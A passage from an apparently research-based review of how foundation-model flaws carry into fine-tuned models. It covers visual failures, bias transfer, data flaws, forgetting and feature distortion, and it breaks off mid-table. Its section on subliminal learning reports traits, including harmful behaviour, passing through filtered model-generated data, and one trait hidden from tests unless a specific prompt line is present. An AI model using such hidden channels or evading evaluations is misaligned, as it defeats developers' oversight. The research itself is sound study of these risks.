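CLIP's image encoder did contain much of the missing information. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which connects CLIP's frozen image encoder to a language model. On pairs of images that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another, CLIP matched 1.9% to their captions and LLaVA matched 93.2%. On the *Eyes Wide Shut?* pairs, CLIP scored 14% and LLaVA 36%. CLIP compares a caption with a single summary of the whole image, whereas LLaVA receives 576 lists of numbers, one for each patch of the image. When Li and colleagues trained their own version of LLaVA on the summary alone, its score on one set of left-or-right pairs fell from 69% to 9%. Whether a system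 inherits this defect therefore depends on which of the base model's outputs it uses.

Newer models still share visual failures, and these also often arise from how the language model uses the visual encoding. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested sixteen models on objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, each shown from two sides. When asked how many blocks there were of each colour, 28 of 30 people got every count right. The best model did so for 7.2% of objects, and Qwen3.5-27B for 3.0%. Yet a small model trained on the visual features that reach Qwen's language model recovered all the counts for 65.0% of objects. Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 examples raised Qwen's score to 68.6%, but the improvement carried over poorly to a related question. The fine-tuned model could name the most common colours from the images in only 35.0% of cases, compared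 with 74.2% when it received its own counts as text.

*Open-Weight MLLMs Cannot Compare What They Cannot Name* (Su and Kreshuk, 2026) reports a more specific failure in five models from four developers. The models saw drawings of two ants and had to decide which had the larger legs, antennae, bristles or mandibles. Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, was right 90.5% of the time about legs but only 38.6% about mandibles, where guessing would give 33%. It almost never recognised highlighted mandibles as mandibles. When Su and Kreshuk highlighted the mandibles in both drawings and called them an "object", its accuracy rose to 81.4%. Three of the other four models also improved a good deal. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports the same weakness with shapes and faces that have no familiar name, even where the encoding retains the information the task needs. Fine-tuning on the task helped, and the improvement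 carried over to shapes the models had not seen.

Repairing the encoder has had modest results. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) describes training that makes CLIP's encodings agree more with DINOv2's. This raised the scores of three CLIP versions by only two to three percentage points on image pairs that CLIP confuses. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports larger gains over the original CLIP models from a different way of fine-tuning the encoder. Tong and colleagues point out that most products already built on the old encoder would need retraining to benefit.

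### Spurious cues and social bias

A base model can also pass on a tendency to rely on the wrong cue. To test this, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained an image classifier on the altered set, and adapted it to other tasks whose images had no squares. Adding a square to test images then made the adapted classifiers misclassify many that they had classified correctly. This happened less often when the base model had been trained on unaltered photographs. The effect appeared after both linear probing and full fine-tuning, but was weaker after full fine-tuning.

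A linear classifier shows why this happens. Let w be its weights, x a training input, y the correct label (0 or 1) and η the size of a training step. Each step changes the weights as follows:

w ← w − η(σ(w·x) − y)x

Each training step on an example x changes the classifier's weights w by a multiple of x. Let v be the direction in the input that represents the yellow square. If v·x = 0 for every example in the adaptation data, no step changes w·v, so the classifier relies on the square exactly as much as before. Some such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than numbers in each input. Deep networks don't follow this rule exactly, but they also learn little about a cue that never appears in the adaptation data.

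Adaptation data that includes the cue but does not link it to any class can remove the model's reliance on it, depending on how the model is adapted. When Salman and colleagues placed yellow squares at random across all the classes, full fine-tuning removed this reliance but linear probing did not. They also tested a more natural bias by training a base model on celebrity photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. The model learned to use gender as a sign of age, and linear probing on a balanced set of men and women did not remove the bias.

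They also found that biases nobody had amplified could transfer. An ordinary ImageNet classifier associates yellow circles with tennis balls. It still reacted to the circles after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with no tennis-ball class, while classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 alone did not. However, a stronger bias in the base model did not reliably lead to a stronger one after adaptation. Putting squares on more of the dog photographs made the base model more sensitive to squares but had no clear effect on the adapted models.

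In language models, by contrast, most studies found little relation between stereotypes before and after fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these studies, which tested models such as BERT. In the experiments of one 2021 study, however, stereotypes did carry over, and reducing them in the base model made the fine-tuned models fairer.

Sivakumar and colleagues studied prompting instead, using four larger models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to choose which occupation the pronoun referred to. The bias for an occupation was the difference between how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. The team measured this first from the model's next-word probabilities and then from its answers to a prompt, with or without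 worked examples. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On a separate test, the lowest correlation was 0.98 for bias about age but 0.42 for bias about nationality. None of the prompts designed to reduce bias did so consistently.

The form of adaptation explains part of the disagreement. Prompting leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so the biases measured before and after adaptation probably have something in common. Fine-tuning can change the weights responsible for a bias if the training examples counter that bias.

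The choice of metric explains another part of the low correlation between bias in base models and bias in their adaptations. Many of the earlier studies used one test for the base and a different one for the adapted model. One compared the probabilities of stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences in the base, then used a separate classifier to score text that the adapted model wrote. Noise in either test lowers the correlation. A standard formula gives the observed correlation as r√(R₁R₂), where r is the true correlation and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the bias carried over perfectly, the observed correlation between two tests with a reliability of 0.3 would be only 0.3.

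A high correlation can also mislead, because the pattern of bias across occupations can stay the same while the amount of bias changes. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be exactly 1. In the largest Llama model, the average bias fell by more than half, from 22% to 10%, with a prompt that contained no examples.

One comparison by Sivakumar and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. They applied their single metric to models before and after instruction tuning, which does change the weights. The bias shrank somewhat, but the correlation was still above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon. The mismatched metrics in earlier studies therefore probably hid some transfer. But instruction tuning covers a wide range of tasks, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of training on thousands of examples that directly contradict a stereotype.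 Salman and colleagues' result with the yellow squares is the best evidence on that question, but it comes from small image classifiers.

### Flaws in the pretraining data

Some of these faults start in the base model's training data. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) argues that such flaws are nearly impossible to avoid. Web datasets contain duplicates, wrong labels, harmful material and too few examples of rare things. Nobody can check billions of items, so the base model picks up the flaws. Fine-tuning may hide the damage without removing it. The people who adapt the model usually can't inspect the original data, and they can't afford to retrain the base model.

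They call the harm that results catastrophic inheritance and define it as

CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down)

Here f describes the base model, which depends on the pretraining data D_up, the network M and the pretraining method A_up. The function g gives the harm after someone adapts that model using the data D_down and the method A_down. The formula lists what the harm depends on but gives no way to calculate it, so the argument relies on examples.

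In experiments that Chen and colleagues summarise, wrong labels in the pretraining data always reduced accuracy under distribution shift, but they reduced accuracy on familiar kinds of data only when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. A model pretrained with 5% wrong labels might therefore do well on a hospital's held-out notes but do worse than a model pretrained with correct labels when used at a new clinic that writes its notes differently.

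Other examples are less clearly inherited defects. In one study, fine-tuning on just ten examples weakened a model's safety behaviour, which is an induced defect. In another example, GPT-3.5's accuracy on medical questions was about 18% lower in languages other than English, but nobody had adapted that model further. Chen and colleagues do cite a rate of inheritance from a 2022 study, in which fine-tuned models inherited weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, including hidden triggers, with a probability of about 50%.

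Developers of a base model can remove some flaws from its data before training. Several teams found that models learned better from data without duplicates. CLIP's developers collected at most 20,000 captioned images for each of 500,000 concepts, so that common concepts would not dominate the data. CLIP generalised better than similar models trained on less balanced data. But many concepts had far fewer than 20,000 images, and chatbots and image generators built on CLIP still do badly on those concepts.

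### Traits passed through model-generated text

Removing bad examples does not always keep a defect from passing on when another model wrote the data. Cloud and colleagues described one such effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the central experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). One copy of a model, the teacher, is instructed to love a certain animal and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format. The researchers fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining numbers without ever showing it the instruction. They then ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a control student, which was trained on numbers from a copy that did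 not receive the instruction.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model often takes on the teacher's preferences. They found the same with harmful behaviour, and when the training data was computer code or written reasoning. The student acquires the trait in training rather than inheriting it from its base model, but whether the trait can pass depends heavily on whether teacher and student share a base model.

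Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights, θ₀. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that carries the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Training the student for one small step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

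Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the inputs are about. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds. The result concerns the direction of a single small step and does not say how strong the trait will become.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic effect. A control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from the control numbers, so inspecting the data would hardly have helped to predict this. But some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

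Results on other tasks are similarly mixed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in eight new tasks. When the student models learned from summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but one for giraffes never did. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences could transfer through accurate paraphrases of ordinary text despite strict filtering, but only two of five transferred strongly.

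In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student need to share. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small language models whose developers trained several versions from different random starting weights or on different data. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median gain in probability for those students, in percentage points.

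| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: students above every control | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: students above every control | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random starting weights, not data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data, not random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "data" means the order of the pretraining data, and for OLMo it means the text itself. Transfer occurred even between models that shared neither initialisation nor data, so a shared initialisation is not necessary. But the effect was far stronger when the teacher and student were copies of the same pretrained model. These results fit the theory better than they first appear to, because the theory's θ₀ is the set of weights at the start of fine-tuning. Two models that begin pretraining with the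 same random weights but learn from different data end up with different weights, and so have different θ₀.

Some of the weaker transfer probably comes from signals that any model could pick up. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that preserved only how often each number appeared, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students 5% to 36%. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students with a different base acquired a trait as strongly as those with the teacher's base in all eight settings tested. It attributes this to relationships between tokens that separately trained models both learn. Using a different base for the student therefore often reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

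The method of fine-tuning can matter as much as the base. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, overturned the finding about intermediate ranks. When they tuned the training step size separately for each rank, transfer weakened steadily as the rank rose. With about 25,800 number lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the teacher's animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. The 87% is close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues report results for the step size that gave the strongest transfer.

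Full fine-tuning can also pass on the trait. Feng and colleagues found that it needed orders of magnitude more data than a low-rank adapter to do so, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting weights, which developers often use to prevent unwanted changes, made transfer stronger.

Developers can in principle remove the signal during training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that traced much of the effect to the few positions in a text where teachers with different preferences would produce different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the training objective weakened the transfer. But a developer needs some idea of which traits to compare to find those positions.

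Testing the student after fine-tuning can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and put a line before each example telling the student that it was ChatGPT. The student's answers mentioned wolves 98% of the time when the test included the same line, but less than 1% of the time when the test used Qwen's standard line instead.

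## When transfer falls short and when fine-tuning erases what the base could do

A base model with no serious defects can still perform poorly after adaptation. The hospital's tool did not learn from fine-tuning to spot dangerous drug combinations in real notes, and fine-tuning made the law firm's tool worse at Spanish. The two problems are connected because weight changes large enough to teach a model a new task can also disrupt what it already does well.

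### Features that pretraining leaves out

In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that a base model trained on varied data may still lack features a new task needs, even if that data included the task itself. They compare a network trained only on the task with one trained on a mixture of tasks and then fitted with a linear probe. Training tends to keep the few features that reduce the error fastest, so the network trained on the mixture may lack features that matter for only part of the mixture.

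The counterexample has two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four kinds of case. The right answer is "yes" when (φ₁, φ₂) is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and "no" when it is (0, 1) or (0, −1). No linear classifier gets all four right, so the best one misclassifies the rarest. If that is (−1, 0), the rule "yes if φ₁ is above one half" classifies the other three correctly, and the network does not need φ₂.

In one of the tasks in the mixture, half the cases are (0, 1) and a quarter each are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A classifier with φ₂ solves it perfectly. A linear probe on φ₁ alone must separate 0 from both 1 and −1 with a single cut-off, so it gets at least a quarter of the cases wrong however many examples it learns from.

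Yang and Bottou's team extend the argument to full fine-tuning by assuming that the weights stay close to their starting values. Fine-tuning then behaves roughly like a linear probe on a much longer list of features, one for each weight. This is a strong assumption, since training that moves the weights further can build new features if there is enough data. Even when the assumption holds, the longer list may well contain features that the last layer lacked.

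Yang and colleagues draw on earlier studies. In two sets of small images, a superficial cue matched the right label 99% of the time during pretraining. Linear probes later fitted to balanced data reached 94% and 81% accuracy, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained directly on balanced data. In a genomics comparison, a small network with no pretraining averaged 0.761, while the best foundation model averaged 0.725. But two other networks trained from scratch scored 0.694 and 0.680, below several of the foundation models, so the choice of small network mattered as much as the lack of pretraining. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments with ResNet, joining the features of several separately trained networks raised transfer accuracy by 9%.

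### A pretraining objective that suits some tasks better than others

What a base model learns also depends on its pretraining task. In *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two foundation models for prostate MRI scans by adapting both to five tasks. ProFound had learned by filling in hidden parts of about 5,000 scans. ProViCNet had learned to tell image patches apart, using data from 4,401 patients, including biopsy results that showed where the lesions were.

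To measure how well a task suited a base, they compared the representations of the task's images before and after fine-tuning. Let A be the set of representations from the base and B the set from the fine-tuned model. The squared maximum mean discrepancy between them is

MMD²(A, B) = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

where k(u, v) = exp(−|u − v|²), which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. The result is 0 if fine-tuning changed nothing, and it grows as the two sets move apart.

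| Task | Distance for ProFound | Distance for ProViCNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting distortion in a scan | 0.006 | 0.781 |
| Outlining lesions | 0.543 | 0.005 |
| Grading how suspicious a scan looks | 0.803 | 0.107 |

The order is roughly reversed between the two models, as one would expect if learning to fill in gaps prepares a model to repair images and learning to tell patches apart prepares it to find lesions. ProFound beat a specialised model by 20.7% at correcting distortion. Pretraining barely helped it grade scans, where it scored 0.634 and the same network trained from scratch scored 0.620. Across the five tasks, the gain over a specialised model tended to shrink as the distance grew, with a correlation below −0.8 for each base model.

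I think that correlation is suggestive at most. It is based on only five tasks per base model, and the two models also differ in architecture and in which layers the team fine-tuned. The paper describes ProFound's encoder as frozen, which should make its distances zero, and it reports the same two gains for both models. Measuring the distance also requires a fine-tuned model, so it can help explain a disappointing result only after fine-tuning.

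### Pretraining for too long

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining, the seemingly obvious remedy for missing features, can make matters worse. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. They used Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training chat assistants, and chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each version.

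Before fine-tuning, the models kept improving as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It performed about as well as a version with half the pretraining. The decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens.

These versions all came from one pretraining run, in which the learning rate fell over time, so the learning rate could have caused the difference. Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every case. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log p per token and is lower for better models. The same amount of noise raised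 perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

Extra pretraining thus makes a model better but also more fragile, and the fragility can eventually outweigh the improvement. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning postpones that point but also limits how much the model can learn.

The team saw no such decline in models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because the test stopped too early. OLMo-1B began to decline at roughly 2,500 tokens per weight, but 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per weight for a 7-billion-weight model. If this ratio determines when the decline starts, which these experiments do not settle, the larger model would start to decline at about 17 trillion tokens.

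### Aerial photographs and tissue slides

When a model does badly on new data, its features may lack the necessary information, or its later layers may misuse good features. In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) separated these possibilities for models that mark shadows in aerial photographs, a step in estimating solar power and correcting temperature maps. They collected 4,500 images from Chicago, Miami and Phoenix, with human-checked shadow outlines. They trained each model on two cities and tested it on the third. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of images from the third city.

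The score was mean intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over shadow and background. Leaving the test city out of the training data lowered the score by 3.5 to 7.8 points, depending on the model. With four times as many training images, the gap was still more than 5 points. The models mostly failed by assigning lower confidence to real shadows, while their confidence about the background hardly changed.

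The team tried to fix the problem by adjusting the brightness of the test images to match the training cities, but this lowered the average score in all nine cases. They also tried eight published methods for coping with distribution shift, and six did worse on average than ordinary training.

Each model has an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a decoder, which turns those features into a shadow map. To find out which part caused the loss of accuracy, Mittal and colleagues retrained each one separately on a quarter of the new city's training images. The table shows the share of the lost accuracy that each repair recovered. A negative number means the model got worse.

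| Model | Decoder retrained | Encoder retrained |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, a vision foundation model | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| MAMNet, a convolutional network | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| OGLANet, a convolutional network | 0.12 | 0.86 |

DINOv3's features contained most of the information needed for the new city, but its decoder was fitted too closely to the old cities. Some language models fail similarly when they cannot use information that their image encoders supply. OGLANet, by contrast, needed new features. On a separate set of satellite images from three other cities, retraining the decoder again helped DINOv3 and MAMNet in every test and hurt OGLANet in every test. This is too little evidence to conclude that foundation models usually fail in the decoder, because the comparison included only one foundation model and no convolutional network pretrained on a similar scale.

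In pathology, by contrast, the features seem to be a large part of the problem. The critical essay *Why Foundation Models in Pathology Are Failing* (Tizhoosh, 2025) describes a study of ten models that represent images of tissue. In nine of them, images grouped more strongly by hospital than by cancer type. A classifier built on such features can learn to recognise one hospital's scanner and then fail at the next hospital. In another study, from Tizhoosh's own group, models searched for slides with the same diagnosis. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed and false matches, were as high as 68% for kidneys and as low as 21% for lungs. Tizhoosh warns that leaked data may have inflated the kidney figure.

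In a third study, of more than 100,000 prostate biopsies, two foundation models were useful when labels were scarce, but a specialised model matched or beat them when there were enough labels. The essay also reports that fully fine-tuning a pathology model often gives lower accuracy than training a linear probe on it.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Training every weight can do worse than training one layer, even though full fine-tuning could in principle reach the same solution as the probe. In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues explained how this happens and called the effect feature distortion.

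A toy version of the hospital's tool shows the steps. Let x₁ be 1 if a note gives a drug's generic name, and let x₂ be 1 if it gives the brand name. The base computes one feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so h is the same for either name. The tool outputs v·h, which should be 1 for either name. Fine-tuning starts with a random output weight, say v = 0.2, and every training note happens to use the generic name.

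The first output is 0.2, so the error is large, and correcting it changes both v and b₁. The gradient for b₂ is the error times v times x₂. Since x₂ is 0 in all the training notes, b₂ stays at 1. With small training steps, b₁ ends at about 1.26 and v at about 0.79. Their product is 1, so the tool gives the right output on the training notes. On a note with the brand name, however, it gives 0.79 × 1 = 0.79 instead of 1, because v adjusted to the increase in b₁ and b₂ did not increase. A linear probe would have changed only v, from 0.2 to 1, and both names would have given the right output.

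Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten image datasets with distribution shift. On average, full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar data and about 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

Their remedy was to fit the probe first and then fine-tune the whole model. In the toy example, v would start at 1, so the error would be zero and b₁ would not change. With real data some error remains, but it starts much smaller and distorts the features less. Probing first beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 10 points on shifted data and about 1 point on familiar data.

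Later results show that distortion is only part of the problem. Mittal and colleagues also trained a decoder on a completely frozen DINOv3, whose features could not be distorted. Holding out the test city from training still lowered performance by 7.1 points in Chicago and by about 2.7 in each of the other cities. A decoder can overfit to its training cities even when the features don't change, and fitting the output layer first does not prevent this.

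Lowering the learning rate also has drawbacks. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) describes a robot model that learned to put mugs on plates. At a lower learning rate, the model still lost its general skills, though more slowly, and it did worse on unfamiliar versions of the new task.

### Forgetting with full fine-tuning and LoRA

Feature distortion harms the new task when its inputs change, while forgetting harms other tasks, such as Spanish in the law firm example. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why supervised fine-tuning can cause forgetting, using a very simple model that divides its probability between one old behaviour and one new one. If the model trains only on examples of the new behaviour, the best solution gives the old one a probability of zero, even though the two do not conflict.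 If examples of the old behaviour are mixed in, which is known as replay, and make up a share λ of the training data, the old behaviour keeps a probability of exactly λ.

Large models usually keep some of their earlier abilities, but the losses can be big. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several language tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. The fully fine-tuned models still had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%, so the LoRA models had learned less to begin with. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared methods that train only a small number of weights, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of the 12 settings.

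A fair comparison of fine-tuning methods has to match how much the model learns with each. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model learned nearly the same number of new answers from a set of medical questions with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model missed 46.5% of the questions it had answered correctly before fine-tuning, and the LoRA model missed 50.4%. Results on three other question sets were similarly close.

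Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. A well-known 2024 study concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but it compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned the new task best. Liu and colleagues tried a range of learning rates on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For any version trained with LoRA, they could find a fully fine-tuned version that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided they used the same optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining. When they kept only the learning rate where each method learned the most, they reproduced the 2024 result.

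Much of LoRA's reputation therefore seems to come from comparisons with full fine-tuning at a learning rate that was too high for retention. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also reports that, with suitable settings, supervised fine-tuning made similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. At high learning rates, scores fell most on tests in which the model had to write something, such as code or a worked solution. They fell less on multiple-choice tests, so a developer who checks only those could miss most of the loss.

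LoRA can be a worse choice than full fine-tuning. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) compares the two methods for teaching a model Brazil's clinical guidelines. The LoRA version learned less and lost more general ability, especially in following instructions. The paper suggests this may be because LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices. Replay helped a little, but the benefit shrank as the training data grew, and replay also reduced how much of the guidelines the model learned.

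### Reinforcement learning and distance from the base

Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning had lost a good deal, most of all when the new task was mathematics. The result was similar for a model that controls a robot arm.

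Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the base gives answer y the probability p(y) and the adapted model gives it q(y), then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y))

Suppose the base model, asked to name a common painkiller, writes "paracetamol" with probability 0.8 and "acetaminophen", another name for the same drug, with probability 0.2. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36. It would be 0 if nothing had changed. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 1.15.

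Both models in the example are always right, but supervised fine-tuning on notes that say "acetaminophen" pushes the model towards that word. Reinforcement learning that rewards either name doesn't push the model to change how often it uses each. More generally, reinforcement learning reinforces correct answers that the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the base model.

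Shenfeld and colleagues claim that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the base, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets, whatever the training method. They tested this most thoroughly on a small network that was shown a picture of a digit and had to name any digit of the same parity (even or odd). They measured forgetting as lost accuracy on pictures of clothes. A curve fitted to the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and the change in the network's internal activity for about half. In their tests on language models, a curve fitted to the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

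The team also worked out which set of correct digit labels was closest to what the base model would have said, and used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that divergence from the base matters more than the training method, and that the correlation between divergence and forgetting doesn't arise only because reinforcement learning happens to reduce both. In the chemistry task, learning from the model's own answers reduced forgetting whether or not the training also penalised wrong ones.

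Their theory and their measurements involve opposite directions of KL divergence. They prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning finds the always-correct solution with the smallest KL(q ‖ p), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(p ‖ q). The two usually rise together, and KL(q ‖ p) predicted forgetting nearly as well in the digit task, at 93%.

### Tests of the KL account in 2026

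Several later results fit the account. In *GFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of a small mathematics model produced the largest divergence and severe forgetting, while reinforcement learning produced little of either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a Gemma model and a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model forgot much more than the Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably closer to the examples. On one hard science test, the fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

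Models trained with reinforcement learning can still forget a great deal. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO are standard reinforcement learning methods. CPO, the team's own variant, discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks.

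| Method | Average accuracy just after each task (%) | Average accuracy after all five (%) | Average on general tests (%), base 59.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

The two standard methods lost 11 and 14 points on the tasks they had learned, while supervised fine-tuning lost 22. They still retained more than fine-tuning did, but far less than the near-perfect retention in the earlier experiments. Luo and colleagues argue that the earlier studies used old or narrow tasks, which were easier to retain.

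They also argue against measuring the divergence on the new task. They prove that if rewards on an old task span a range of width R, the average reward on that task can change by at most R·√(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between the old and new models' whole answers to the old task's questions. With rewards of 0 or 1 and K = 0.02, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. The divergence on the new task gives no similar bound unless the two tasks are alike. Adding a penalty on that divergence made the models learn less without reliably reducing forgetting. However, someone adapting a general-purpose model cannot list all its old tasks, which is why Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a measure that needs only the new one.

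*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, using the same Qwen model and a similar science task. The model trained by reinforcement learning retained more of what the base could do than the one trained by supervised fine-tuning, even though its KL divergence from the base was larger. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (small components that pass information between words) that the base used for the task, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

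This test differed from the earlier one in that Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the supervised fine-tuned model. Their result is also compatible with the bound that Luo and colleagues proved, because an upper limit on forgetting allows a model to change a lot and forget little, as when it swaps "paracetamol" for "acetaminophen". A small divergence on the old tasks is therefore reassuring, but a large one on any task is only a reason to test further.

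How the weights are updated matters in reinforcement learning too. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics with full fine-tuning cut its score on a reasoning test from 0.458 to 0.222, while the LoRA version scored 0.467. Because the learning rate affects these comparisons so much, one set of runs is weak evidence about which method is better in general. Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at the task it is being trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that training erased the ability to solve some of them, and later training never restored it. Replaying earlier successful solutions kept more problems solvable when the model had many attempts.

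### Loss of general ability outside the target task

Whether fine-tuning harms other abilities depends on the data as well as the method. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, developed a way to estimate the harm before training. The person adapting the model first chooses reference prompts, on which its behaviour should stay the same. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence from the base on those prompts is approximately

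½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where the matrix F, known as the Fisher information, records how strongly the base's answers respond to a change in each direction. Some directions barely affect the reference answers, and others affect them a lot. Only the base and the prompts are needed to estimate F.

The team then computes the gradient of each possible training example, which shows how that example would change the weights. Their entanglement score is the share of examples that would improve the target skill partly by moving the weights in directions the reference answers are sensitive to. The table gives the scores for versions of OLMo-2-7B in four settings, and how much other abilities changed after training on randomly chosen examples.

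| Training examples | Entanglement | Change in other abilities |
|---|---|---|
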